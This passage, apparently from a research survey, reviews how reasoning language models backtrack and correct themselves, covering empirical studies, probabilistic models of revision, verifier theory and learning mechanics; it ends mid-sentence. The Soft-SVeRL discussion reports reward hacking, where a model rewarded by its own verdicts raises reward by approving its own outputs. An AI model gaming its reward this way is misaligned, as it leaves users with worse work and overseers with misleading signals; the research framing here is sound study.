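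*First Try Matters* (2025) varied the amount of reflection in the training text. The researchers cut long traces off after one to six reflections, had a model finish each one coherently, and fine-tuned models on the six resulting sets, which all had the same total number of tokens. Models trained on more reflection were more accurate and wrote longer outputs. Those trained on the six-reflection set wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per output than those trained on the one-reflection set. But higher final accuracy doesn't show that the extra reflection corrected more errors, because the same training could have improved the models' first answers.

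### Backtracking against independent attempts

Even if training teaches a model to backtrack, the extra text uses computing power that could go to several fresh attempts instead. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Tian Qin and colleagues compared the two approaches using equal computing power. They trained small models from scratch on Countdown with four numbers and on hard Sudoku puzzles. For each game, one model learned from the full record of a program's search, including its dead ends, while the other learned only from the correct solutions and made several independent attempts at test time.

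Independent attempts did better than backtracking on Countdown but worse on Sudoku. On Countdown, the backtracking model imitated a search program that solved only 57% of problems, and it copied the program's inefficient order of search. Making this model larger, up to 144 million parameters, did not help. The model trained only on solutions found shorter routes and solved most problems within ten attempts. On Sudoku, the search program solved about 98% of puzzles, so imitating it did not limit the backtracking model in the same way.

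The researchers also attribute the difference to the depth of the search. As an illustration, if each choice has a 95% chance of being right, an attempt at a Countdown problem with three operations succeeds 86% of the time (0.95³), while an attempt at a Sudoku that needs 60 choices succeeds less than 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). Starting the Sudoku again also discards all the correct digits. Revising one choice therefore becomes more valuable as solutions get longer.

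Writing out every step also hurt performance. The Countdown model caught up with independent attempts when Qin and colleagues left one step out of each training search, so that the model had to work out that step internally.

The comparison gives independent attempts an advantage because it counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. Recognizing the right attempt is trivial in these games but not in most mathematics, where a model would have to choose among its own answers. Backtracking may therefore be more useful outside such puzzles than the Countdown result suggests.

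### New abilities or better use of old ones

If reasoning training only improves the use of existing skills, the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If the base model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. Training could raise the single-attempt rate to 80% on this problem, even though the base model could already solve it.

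Several studies have found that training raises accuracy on one attempt but lowers pass@*k* for large *k*, sometimes below the base model's. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) links this loss to points in the training solutions where several next steps look equally promising but the text shows only one. In a path-finding task on a network, fine-tuned models became highly confident at such points, whether or not they chose the right branch. Forcing more variety in the first tokens of a solution recovered some of the lost answers, so training had suppressed these solutions without erasing them.

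This supports the view that training mostly redistributes what a model can already do, but pass@*k* is a poor test of self-correction. A base model might calculate 17 × 24 correctly in one attempt out of twenty, which would give it a high pass@64, yet never correct the wrong answer 398 after writing it. Training that taught it to recover from that error would add a new ability, even though the model could already solve the problem.

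Qin and colleagues' reinforcement learning on Countdown provides some evidence for both sides. After this training, the model trained only on solutions solved about two-fifths of the test problems on its first attempt, and these were problems it could already solve within 64 attempts. But the backtracking model solved nearly 70%, well above the 57% its search program had solved, and its search no longer resembled the program's. It trained on the same problems as before, so new examples didn't cause the improvement. It might still have found these solutions occasionally before reinforcement learning, in which case the training made a rare strategy common.

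The claim that training mostly teaches models when to revise is therefore best supported for reinforcement learning on base models that already show the behaviour. *Backtracking is Decorative* similarly claims that reinforcement learning adds only the gate, which controls when a model revises. The claim is much less secure for distilled models, whose internals researchers have studied most. It also depends on the pretraining data. If that data contained reasoning traces, as it did for the base model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a skill that seems to have been in the base model all along may have come from the text of earlier thinking models.

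## Mathematical models of self-correction

Mathematical models can predict how much correction to expect from a given ability to notice and fix errors. Comparing models across training stages does not show this, only what training adds. Most mathematical models start from a few rates, such as the chance of an error at each step, and derive the resulting accuracy. A few try to prove that training itself produces self-correction. How well a mathematical model explains self-correction depends mainly on whether it derives the ability to detect errors or assumes it.

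### How errors add up

Suppose a solution takes 50 steps, each with a 2% chance of error. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the answer, the chance of success is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If the model repairs 70% of its errors, only 0.6% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of success becomes

0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.74.

Repair helps more as the number of steps grows. Over 200 steps, it raises the chance of success from about 2% to 30%. High reliability is harder to reach, since the model would have to repair nearly 90% of its errors to have a 90% chance of success over 50 steps.

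Independence is the weakest assumption here, because errors concentrate on hard problems. Suppose half the problems have no risk of error and the other half have a 4% risk at each step. The average risk is still 2%, but 56% of solutions succeed without any repair, and repairing 70% of errors adds 21 percentage points to the success rate instead of 38. The calculation also ignores correct steps that a model might make wrong while looking for errors.

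Reasoning in steps can help even though errors add up in this way. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat each step as a choice among *m* options. Assuming that a trained network interpolates smoothly between its training examples, they derive a chance of error proportional to *m*^(2/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions in which the inputs effectively vary. Choosing directly among *N* answers gives a chance of error proportional to *N*^(2/*d*). Reaching the same answer through *n* choices, with *mⁿ* = *N*, gives one proportional to at most *n* × *m*^(2/*d*).

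With *d* = 3 and *N* = 1,000, the direct choice has an error of 100 units, while three choices among ten options have an error of about 14. The error is lowest, at about 12.5, when *m* = e^(*d*/2), or roughly 4.5 options per step. Ten choices between two options raise it to about 16. This would explain why longer reasoning helps up to a point and then hurts, though the derivation treats upper bounds on the error as the error itself. It also sums the errors of all the steps, so a wrong choice counts as a failure even if the model could have reversed it.

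### Repeated revision

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, model what happens when a language model answers a question, sees its answer, answers again, and so on. Let *a* be the current accuracy, *k* the chance that a right answer stays right, and *r* the chance that the model fixes a wrong one. The next round's right answers are the right ones it keeps plus the wrong ones it fixes:

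*a*′ = *ka* + *r*(1 − *a*).

Accuracy stops changing when *a*′ = *a*, which happens at

*L* = *r* / (1 − *k* + *r*).

Subtracting *L* from both sides of the first equation gives *a*′ − *L* = (*k* − *r*)(*a* − *L*). Each round therefore multiplies the distance from *L* by *k* − *r*, and after *t* rounds

*a*ₜ = *L* − (*k* − *r*)ᵗ (*L* − *a*₀).

The table shows two models that start at 60% accuracy and fix a fifth of their wrong answers in each round (*r* = 0.2). They differ only in how often they change a right answer to a wrong one.

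| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.95 | 60% | 65% | 69% | 75% | 80% |
| *k* = 0.85 | 60% | 59% | 58% | 57% | 57% |

Revision helps only if *r*/(1 − *k*) is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), which is hard to achieve when the model is usually right. In a 2023 study by Huang, Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 started at 95.5% accuracy on GSM8K. At that level, a model must be about 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, so it isn't surprising that GPT-4's accuracy fell after revision.

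Yang and colleagues estimated *k* and *r* from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. They tested the predictions on a selection of the 64 combinations of eight models and eight datasets. None of the models was a thinking model. Over five rounds, measured accuracy stayed close to the predicted curves and approached the predicted limit without passing it. When they set Llama-3-8B's starting accuracy to values between 0 and 100%, it always converged to the same level. The prompt "Are you sure?" makes models abandon right answers, and with it the same model's accuracy on GSM8K fell towards a lower limit, as the theory predicts.

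The fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many smooth curves look alike over five rounds. The derivation also treats *k* and *r* as constants. This is reasonable for a single question, because the question stays the same and the model sees only its latest answer. But a dataset contains different questions, and over several rounds a growing share of the remaining wrong answers comes from questions on which the model can't correct itself.

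Suppose *k* is 0.95 throughout, but *r* is 0.38 for half the questions and 0.02 for the other half. If both halves start at 60%, the first round gives 65%, as in the first row of the table. After five rounds, accuracy is 69%, but the theory predicts 75%. Accuracy eventually falls to 58%, below where it started. Yang and colleagues found that *k* and *r* stayed nearly constant over the rounds they measured, so their data may not have had this problem. Data from only one round of revision can't rule it out.

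They state that the theory does not cover long chains of thought. In a thinking model's trace, every earlier attempt stays in the context, so the chance of a correction may depend on the whole history. The theory also does not explain what produces *k* and *r*. A model could have a high *r* because it finds its mistakes or because it is good at solving the problem again.

### How good a detector has to be

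The two-state model can still show what recomputation achieves by itself. Suppose a thinking model never checks its answer, but either copies it or, with some fixed probability, solves the problem again from scratch with accuracy *p*. Substituting its *k* and *r* into the formula gives *L* = *p*, so revision moves accuracy towards that of a fresh attempt but not beyond it.

To do better, the model has to redo wrong answers more often than right ones. If it redoes a share *w* of its wrong answers and a share *v* of its right ones, the same algebra gives

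*L*/(1 − *L*) = (*w*/*v*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose each fresh attempt is independent of the last and is right with probability *p*. If a model repeatedly checks its answer, each time redoing a fraction *w* of wrong answers and *v* of right ones, it eventually multiplies the odds of a right answer by *w*/*v*. With *p* = 0.6, *w* = 0.6 and *v* = 0.2, accuracy rises from 60% to 82%. Recomputing answers can fix every error, but the gain over a single attempt comes entirely from detection, because the model redoes wrong answers more often than right ones.

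In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for separate steps. They assume that a problem needs *n* steps and that the transformer proposes a right step with probability μ. Without checking, the chance of a right answer is μⁿ, as in the first calculation above. With checking, the transformer accepts or rejects each proposal and retries the step after a rejection. It rejects a share *e*₋ of right steps and accepts a share *e*₊ of wrong ones.

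With unlimited attempts, only the accepted steps matter. The chance that an accepted step is right is

μ(1 − *e*₋) / [μ(1 − *e*₋) + (1 − μ)*e*₊],

and the chance of a right final answer is this number to the power *n*. The fraction is at least μ exactly when *e*₋ + *e*₊ ≤ 1, in other words when the model rejects wrong steps at least as often as right ones.

Even a poor detector can therefore raise the chance of success. In the example with 50 steps and a 2% error rate, a detector that misses 70% of wrong steps and rejects 20% of right ones raises it from 36% to 41%. One that misses 30% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones raises it to 73%. False alarms mainly make the process take longer. The expected number of attempts is *n* divided by the chance of acceptance, which is about 63 for the poor detector and 53 for the better one.

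The theorem depends on a retry being as likely to succeed as the first attempt, but a model that has wrongly written 17 × 24 = 398 may well write it again. Yu and colleagues also analyse the case where a rejection indicates that the step is difficult for the model, and the limit on false rejections is stricter in that case.

Yu and colleagues tested the theory on very small transformers, with 1 to 16 million parameters, trained from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku. Checking improved accuracy in most cases, but the gain was much smaller when the model rejected many correct steps. The models learned to check from labels produced by a program that identified the correct steps, so they didn't discover how to check by themselves.

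Reinforcement learning on final answers then raised accuracy in multiplication without improving the detector. The 4- and 16-million-parameter models rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limit on steps in training, which made false alarms more harmful than missed errors. Accuracy hardly changed on numbers longer than those in training. This is direct evidence that outcome-based training can improve results by making a detector more lenient, at least in models this small.

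### When checking is easier than solving

A model can gain from checking its own work only if it can recognize a right answer more reliably than it can produce one. This difference is called the generation–verification gap. It is large for Sudoku, because filling in a grid can take a long search, while checking it only requires looking for repeated digits in each row, column and block.

For multiplication, the gap is smaller. A wrong product looks much like a right one, and the obvious check is to multiply again. Some partial checks take less computation. One is to add up the digits of each number, repeating until a single digit remains. For 17 × 24, this turns 17 into 8 and 24 into 6. Their product, 48, becomes 12 and then 3. The right answer, 408, also becomes 3, but 398 becomes 2. The mismatch proves that 398 is wrong but doesn't show where the mistake is or what the right answer is. A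 model using this check could detect the error but would still have to recompute the product to fix it.

Yu and colleagues let the models return to earlier steps, because when every attempt at a step fails, the error may lie further back. They prove that going back helps on long enough problems if the model rejects steps more often after an undetected error than when the earlier steps are correct, and if it makes enough attempts before giving up on a step. Sudoku tends to meet the first condition because a wrong digit soon causes visible conflicts. In multiplication, nothing in the current line shows that an earlier line was wrong. As predicted, going back improved results on Sudoku but not on multiplication.

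A verifier also helps when a model samples several complete answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, compare taking the most common answer with letting a perfect verifier choose. They prove that voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples and the verifier only on the order of 1/Δ, where Δ is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and the leading wrong answer 30%, five samples will include a right answer for the verifier to pick 92% of the time. Voting needs roughly 140 samples to be equally reliable.

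A model that checks itself has no perfect verifier. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a large thinking model, describes verification as easier than generation and notes that it typically earns higher rewards. The higher rewards are weak evidence that verification is easier, since a model can often get a yes-or-no question right by guessing. When progress stalled, the developers used verification as an extra training task and took precautions against shortcuts.

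*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) shows why such precautions matter. If the reward comes from the model's own verdict, the model can raise it by writing better answers or by approving whatever it writes. Both behaviors depend on the same parameters, and the reward doesn't favor the first over the second. In one run without safeguards, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points in 400 training steps. Outcome-based training on problems with known answers avoids this collapse because the reward comes from outside the model.

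*Soft-SVeRL* raises another problem for any self-check. A verifier may do well on a standard test but still fail on the model's own output, where the same bias can produce an error and then approve it. In Ye and colleagues' small models, a wrong internal judgement similarly led to a mistake. To apply Yu and colleagues' theorem, researchers therefore need the values of *e*₊ for the model's own errors, which they can't safely estimate from planted errors.

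### Transformers that use feedback

Detecting that an answer is wrong helps only if the network can use that information. Two theoretical papers show that a transformer can use such feedback when it is already in the input.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, consider a model whose context contains a question, several attempted answers and a rating for each. The answers are vectors, so an attempt can be more or less close to the true answer, which is a linear function of the question. The aim is to produce a closer answer without changing the model's weights.

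Take two attempts, *y*₁ and *y*₂, where *y*₁ has the higher rating. A standard ranking objective, the Bradley–Terry model, rewards a prediction for being closer to *y*₁ than to *y*₂. One step of gradient descent on this objective moves the prediction by

2ηβ₂(*y*₁ − *y*₂).

Here η is the step size, and β₂, which is between 0 and 1, is larger when the current prediction is close to the worse attempt. The prediction moves in the direction from the worse attempt to the better one.

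Wang and colleagues then choose attention weights that carry out this calculation. One attention head picks out the attempt with the highest rating. Another averages the attempts, giving more weight to those near the current prediction. The difference between the two heads' outputs gives the step above. For *N* attempts, they stack *N* − 1 blocks, each of which uses the best remaining attempt and then excludes it.

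This existence proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that real thinking models have them. In a simulation, however, 20-layer transformers did learn to produce better answers as the number of rated attempts grew. Their errors increased when the researchers replaced some ratings with random numbers, and models with only five layers did much worse.

The ratings serve as the error detector, and the theorem takes them as input. Wang and colleagues found that self-correction in real models also depends on accurate ratings. On questions that test for social bias, Vicuna-7B improved most in the categories where it judged its own answers most accurately. It benefited from up to three rounds of revision when given correct external ratings, but got worse after about one round when it used its own. The theory also fits mathematical reasoning poorly. In multiplication,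 for example, moving partway from one wrong answer towards another seldom gives the right one.

Huang, Li and colleagues prove a result about choosing between methods. They start with several expert transformers, at least one of which handles the current question nearly as well as possible. From these they build a single wider transformer that picks an expert, writes an answer as that expert would, reads a score from an external verifier, and picks again. The scores accumulate in the context, so the model can learn which expert to use while it works. After *T* rounds, the expected score of its answer is within

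λ + reg(*T*)

of the best possible. Here λ is the shortfall of the best expert, and reg(*T*) is the remaining cost of not yet knowing which expert that is. This cost shrinks as *T* grows.

The researchers implement this in one network by placing the experts' attention heads side by side. A special token identifies the chosen expert, and the other experts' heads direct all their attention to that token and so contribute nothing. This is learning in the sense of online learning theory, in which a learner uses feedback on earlier choices to improve later ones. It resembles a thinking model switching approaches more than one going back to replace 398 with 408.

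Their experiment is less demanding than the theorem. The model sees a logic formula and a string of five letters. It has to copy the string if some assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula, and reverse it otherwise. Without feedback, each of the three larger models answered correctly 63% of the time. With a verifier, they reached 93 to 99%. But a model that has learned the task has only two sensible answers to choose from, so telling it that one is wrong reveals the other. The result shows that the models can use a reliable verdict, but it shows little about whether they can find or repair an error.

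Real verifiers make mistakes, and a long search can amplify the effects of those mistakes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a method with guarantees against this amplification for verifiers that judge unfinished answers. The method occasionally erases part of the text and generates it again. A thinking model can't erase text it has already generated, and the method also needs a separate verifier.

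### Whether training produces a detector

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for right answers during training and had no verifier in its input. A proof that such training leads to self-correction would therefore have to show how an error detector arises. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this setting.

In their task, the input lists the links of two separate chains, each with *n* points, and gives a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward of 1 if that end is the right one. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every case by writing out intermediate points. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, it cannot solve every case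 in a single step.

The model can move forward along a chain, move backward, or switch to the other chain. High reward doesn't require an efficient route. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct a model that mostly moves backward and whose route can be made arbitrarily long. It still reaches the right end eventually because it almost never switches chains.

They then prove that training leads the model to take the direct route. Because the network treats all points alike at the start, its behaviour can be described by three probabilities, one for each kind of move. If the model never jumps to a distant point or across to the other chain, it is likely to finish correctly. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, and the expected reward falls to one half. The researchers use this to derive how the expected reward changes with each probability. Training raises the probability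 of a forward move and lowers the other two, until each step is a forward move with probability at least 1 − ε. This takes time at most proportional to *n*²/(*c*ε²), where *c* is the share of training examples that start near the end of a chain.

Training needs those easy examples. If every example starts far from the end, the model almost never gets there without a jump, so the reward carries almost no information and the model barely changes, even if training time grows exponentially with *n*. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-3B on a more complex task, systems of arithmetic equations in which each variable can depend on several others. Training only on the hardest problems gave 53% accuracy on such problems, while training on a mixture of easy and hard ones gave 96%.

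The proof relies on strong simplifications: one layer, no softmax in the attention, exact gradients, and a model that already prefers forward to backward moves. The researchers found similar behaviour in experiments that dropped most of these simplifications.

But the theorem doesn't cover recovery from error. In the network it analyses, each point depends only on the one before it. Once the model has switched to the wrong chain, nothing in its state shows that it started on the other. It can return only by another accidental switch, and training makes switches rarer. The theorem predicts that errors and backtracking both decline, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's use of reflective words rose during training. In terms of the first calculation in this section, the theorem explains how training lowers the 2% error rate, but not how a model repairs 70% of its errors.

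Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, address recovery directly and claim "a first-principles mechanistic explanation for self-correction in thinking models". They divide a trace into attempts at an answer and decisions to stop or try again. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, *c* the chance of stopping after a right attempt, and *w* the chance of trying again after a wrong one. If attempts are independent, the final accuracy is

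*pc* / [*pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)].

The numerator is the chance of stopping with a right answer, and the denominator is the chance of stopping at all.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B to multiply four-digit and five-digit numbers, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating solutions that contained retries, and tested both versions on other sizes. On three-digit by six-digit products, the reinforcement-trained model was right 90% of the time and the imitation-trained model 49%. On three-digit by nine-digit products, they were right 34% and 0% of the time. As the problems got harder, the reinforcement-trained model kept rejecting 40 to 60% of its wrong answers, while the imitation-trained model's rejection rate fell towards zero. The formula reproduces the reinforcement-trained model's accuracy well; for example, *p* = 0.2, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.5 give 33%. However, the three rates come from the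 same outputs as the accuracy, so the agreement mainly confirms that the attempts are close to independent.

The theoretical argument concerns gradients. All tokens in a trace share its advantage, so attempts and decisions receive equally weighted feedback. But the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point adds up over tokens, so it is large for an attempt with hundreds of tokens and small for a decision. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this leaves reinforcement learning room to improve decisions. They argue that imitation resembles the penalty without the reward, and so fails to teach good decisions.

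This doesn't derive self-correction, because equal weighting doesn't imply that the model will learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. The argument about length is also weaker than it seems, because the reward's gradient is also a sum over tokens, with hundreds of terms for an attempt and few for a decision. The researchers state that they don't address convergence, or where training ends up. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) claims to fill that gap with convergence rates and a stability condition for self-correction trained by reinforcement learning.

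The claim that imitation fails is also too broad. Zhao and colleagues' own imitation-trained model scored 94% on multiplying three-digit by five-digit numbers, compared with 5% for the original model. Ye and colleagues taught small models to correct themselves purely by training on corrected text, and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 learned to backtrack by imitation.

None of these results derives an error detector.

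| Result | Source of the error signal | What replaces the error |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | two measured rates | not specified |
| Yu and colleagues | two assumed rates, learned from labels in the experiments | a new attempt at the step |
| Wang and colleagues | ratings in the input | a move towards the better answer |
| Huang, Li and colleagues | an external verifier | an answer from another expert |
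| *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* | an external verifier with errors | newly generated text |
| Zhao and colleagues | rates measured after training | a new attempt at the answer |
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | none | nothing, but errors become rarer |

A short calculation shows how far outcome-based training could get by itself. Suppose a model has just written an answer that is right with probability *a*. If it stops, its expected reward is *a*. If it writes "Wait" and revises once, its expected reward is *ka* + *r*(1 − *a*). Let π be the probability of "Wait" and *z* the score from which the network computes it. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to *z* is

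π(1 − π) × [*r*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *k*)*a*].

This is positive when *a* is below *r*/(1 − *k* + *r*), which is also the limit *L* in the two-state model. With *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.95, training makes "Wait" more likely after answers with less than an 80% chance of being right and less likely after the others. Lowering *k* to 0.85 lowers the threshold to 57%.

Outcome-based reward can therefore train a model to backtrack in response to a signal that tracks correctness, which fits the evidence that base models already compute such signals without acting on them. The reward favours backtracking when the chance of being right falls below a threshold, as in the confidence explanation. An error monitor would satisfy the same rule, because detecting that 398 is wrong lowers that chance, so the reward does not favour one mechanism over the other. The calculation also assumes that the activations already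 contain information about *a*, and a general theory of training would have to explain why they should.

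## Whether a first-principles theory of training can account for self-correction

Researchers disagree about whether a general theory of training is possible. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that one is emerging and that it will resemble physics. The paper calls this theory "learning mechanics" because training moves a network's weights through a space of possible values, much as forces move an object. The paper is about neural networks in general. Whether the theory could explain why a thinking model replaces 398 with 408 depends on what counts as an explanation.

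### The case for learning mechanics

In their sense, a first-principles theory starts from the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule. The simplest learning rule is gradient descent,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇*L*(θₜ),

where θ stands for the weights, *L* for the objective that training minimizes, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Theorists may make temporary assumptions about the trained network, but they must eventually derive them from these ingredients. By this standard, a theory that assumes a network can detect errors is unfinished.

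Engineers can write down all four ingredients and record every weight during training, so Simon and colleagues think the main obstacle to a theory is the complexity of billions of weights interacting nonlinearly. They think a theory should predict coarse aggregate statistics rather than follow each weight, just as the ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without following any molecule.

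They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is possible.

| Line of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly | Networks without nonlinear parts learn the strongest patterns in the data first |
| Limits that simplify the mathematics | In infinitely wide networks, the scaling of the output determines whether internal features change during training |
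| Simple empirical laws | Test loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and network size |
| Settings that theorists can separate from the rest of training | With the right scaling rule, a learning rate tuned on a narrow network also suits a wide one |
| Behaviour common to many systems | Networks with different architectures and training data learn similar representations |

The curvature of the loss is an example of what such a theory can and cannot yet explain. When gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature *s* typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there. With a learning rate of 0.01, this boundary is 200. If the loss along one direction is ½*sx*², a step changes *x* to (1 − η*s*)*x*, so *x* changes sign at every step and grows when η*s* is greater than 2. Theorists can also explain how the network avoids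 diverging at the boundary, but Simon and colleagues list as unsolved why curvature rises towards it in realistic networks.

### Three meanings of "account for"

A theory could account for self-correction by showing that a network is capable of it, by predicting how often it happens, or by deriving the circuit responsible.

Theorists have already shown, under simplifying assumptions, that transformers can self-correct, as Wang and colleagues did by constructing attention weights. But transformers can represent many behaviours that training never produces. Simon and colleagues say the field began with questions about what networks can represent, and they want theory to predict what trained networks do.

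Predicting how often a model corrects itself is closer to their aim, because a correction rate is an average over many traces. Once theorists have measured the rate, they can extrapolate it across rounds of revision with the two-state model. The steady rise in recovery from planted errors during OLMo-2's pretraining might support a similar extrapolation across models. Computing the rate from the four ingredients is much harder. Even for test loss, which has the best-established empirical laws, Simon and colleagues say that no framework can reliably predict those laws' exponents in advance across realistic settings.

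A theory that predicts test loss well might still explain little about self-correction. Suppose two models read a 5,000-token trace in which "Wait" follows 398. One gives "Wait" a probability of 10% at that point, the other gives it 90%, and they agree on every other token. Their total loss on the trace differs by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, which is 0.0004 per token. Their average loss is nearly the same, although one model would go back at that point nine times as often as the other. A theory of self-correction therefore needs to predict a more specific statistic, but Simon and colleagues warn that most aggregate statistics obey no simple law.

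Deriving the circuit is the most demanding of the three. At most, a theory could derive the kind of circuit, for example that some attention heads would compare each result with the target. It couldn't predict which heads would do this. In Lee and colleagues' Countdown model, the check depended on three particular heads, but exchanging the positions of two heads within a layer leaves a network's output unchanged, so architecture and data alone can't determine which head takes which role.

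Simon and colleagues leave the description of particular circuits to mechanistic interpretability, the search for understandable features and circuits in trained networks. They compare interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Simon said it would be very difficult to explain cognition from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without using atomic physics.

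Most of the evidence on self-correction is biology in this sense. Physics could help by testing the assumptions behind that evidence. Every steering-vector experiment, for example, assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. *Backtracking is Decorative* reports a gate that no single direction could reproduce, so the assumption may fail for part of the mechanism. If a theory could derive when features form single directions, researchers would know whether to expect such cases.

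### Fourier features in modular addition

Theory has come closest to deriving a circuit in modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock. If numbers wrap round at 7, then 5 + 4 = 2. Interpretability researchers had found that small networks trained on this task turn each number into a rotation around a circle and combine the rotations. Such a network scores each candidate answer *c* to *a* + *b* with terms of the form

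cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*),

where *p* is the number at which counting starts again and *k* is a frequency. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. Because these terms are waves, the corresponding patterns in the weights are called Fourier features.

Other sets of weights also fit all the data, so the question is why training produces this one. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived the answer from a single principle, margin maximization. The margin on one example is the score of the right answer minus that of the highest-scoring wrong one, and a network's margin is its smallest margin on any example. An existing theorem shows that as a penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the networks that best meet the training objective approach the largest margin possible for their weight size.

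Morwani and colleagues studied a network with one layer of at least 4(*p* − 1) hidden neurons, each of which squares its input. They proved that in any solution with the largest margin, each neuron uses a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

An example with *p* = 7, where there are three distinct frequencies, shows why the network needs all of them. With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.62, a margin of 0.38. With the average of all three, the right answer still scores 1, but every wrong answer scores −0.17, so the margin is 1.17. Spreading the weights over all three frequencies therefore roughly triples the margin without increasing the size of the weights, as measured in the proof.

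Several features of the setup made the proof possible. The dataset contains every possible sum, and its symmetry makes all of them equally hard, so Morwani and colleagues could guess that the best network would have the same margin on each. The neurons' outputs add up, which allowed them to find the best single neuron first and then combine copies of it at different frequencies. They chose a measure of weight size that suits the squaring neurons. The theorem describes the best possible network but doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach it.

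In experiments, networks of this kind approached the predicted margin, with weights that matched the theory. A network with a more common type of neuron, which the theorem doesn't cover, also learned Fourier features. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), on which Kunin also worked, describes training on a closely related task as a series of steps in which the network learns one Fourier feature after another. It also notes that researchers have observed similar features in large language models doing arithmetic, so the result may apply beyond small networks.

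This is the best precedent for deriving a circuit, although researchers had seen the features before anyone derived them. It also suggests what a theory of error detection might look like. After "5 + 4 = 3", the averaged score for the written answer is −0.17, compared with 1 after "5 + 4 = 2", so the features that compute a sum could also check one. The theorem doesn't show that training would build such a check, because the network only produces answers and never takes one as input. Another difficulty is that in small language models the comparison happens before most of the addition, as Bertolazzi and colleagues found.

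Extending the method to mathematical arguments would be harder still. The proof for modular addition can treat one sum as representative of all the others, but the steps of an argument can be wrong in many unrelated ways, and no known symmetry turns one kind of mistake into another.

### The links in a full derivation

A full derivation of self-correction would start from corrections in the training text, show how they lead a network to represent whether a reasoning step is valid, explain how reward changes the use of that representation, and trace the resulting behaviour over thousands of tokens. Theorists have made more progress on some of these parts than on others.

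A language model can predict retractions better by representing whether each step is valid, if writers retract wrong steps more often than right ones. Suppose 2% of the steps in a text are wrong, and writers retract 30% of the wrong steps and 1% of the right ones. A model that could tell wrong steps from right ones would predict retractions better by about 0.02 bits per step. These rates are invented, and a theory would need the real ones. The gain is small, but it recurs throughout the text. If language models learn strong patterns first, as the simplified networks do, they might learn a pattern this weak late, which would fit the gradual improvement during pretraining.

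Putting more corrections in the training text doesn't reliably make models correct themselves more often. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that supervised training on inserted errors did not significantly improve any model tested, even on toy tasks. The models failed to apply what they had learned to their own errors. Zhao and colleagues cite another experiment in which models changed wrong answers to right ones only 3 to 5% of the time, regardless of the share of corrections in the fine-tuning data.

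Ye and colleagues, by contrast, succeeded in teaching small models to self-correct by training them from scratch on data with inserted errors. A theory of this link would have to explain the difference. The inserted errors may have resembled the models' own errors more closely in one setting than in the other, or light training may not be enough to teach the skill.

The theories discussed so far do not explain how a model comes to represent validity, partly because "feature" has no agreed mathematical definition, which Simon and colleagues list among their open problems.

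Zhao and colleagues identify one quantity that would be useful to represent, the value of a state, which is the reward a model can expect if it continues from there. They suggest that a network could learn one representation of value and use it both to write answers and to decide whether to revise them. Their argument explains why such a representation would help, but it doesn't show that training creates one, and GRPO has no separate component that learns to estimate value. If a network did learn value, the signal would fit the confidence explanation better than the idea of a pure error monitor, because the expected reward can be low when a problem is hard, even if every step so far is right.

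**The effect of reward** is the best-developed link, but Ran-Milo and colleagues' proof of how reward changes a network doesn't cover recovery from error.

Learning mechanics offers another approach. If the weights move only slightly from their starting values θ₀, the network's output is approximately

*f*(*x*; θ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Training on one input *x* then changes the output for another input *x*′ roughly in proportion to

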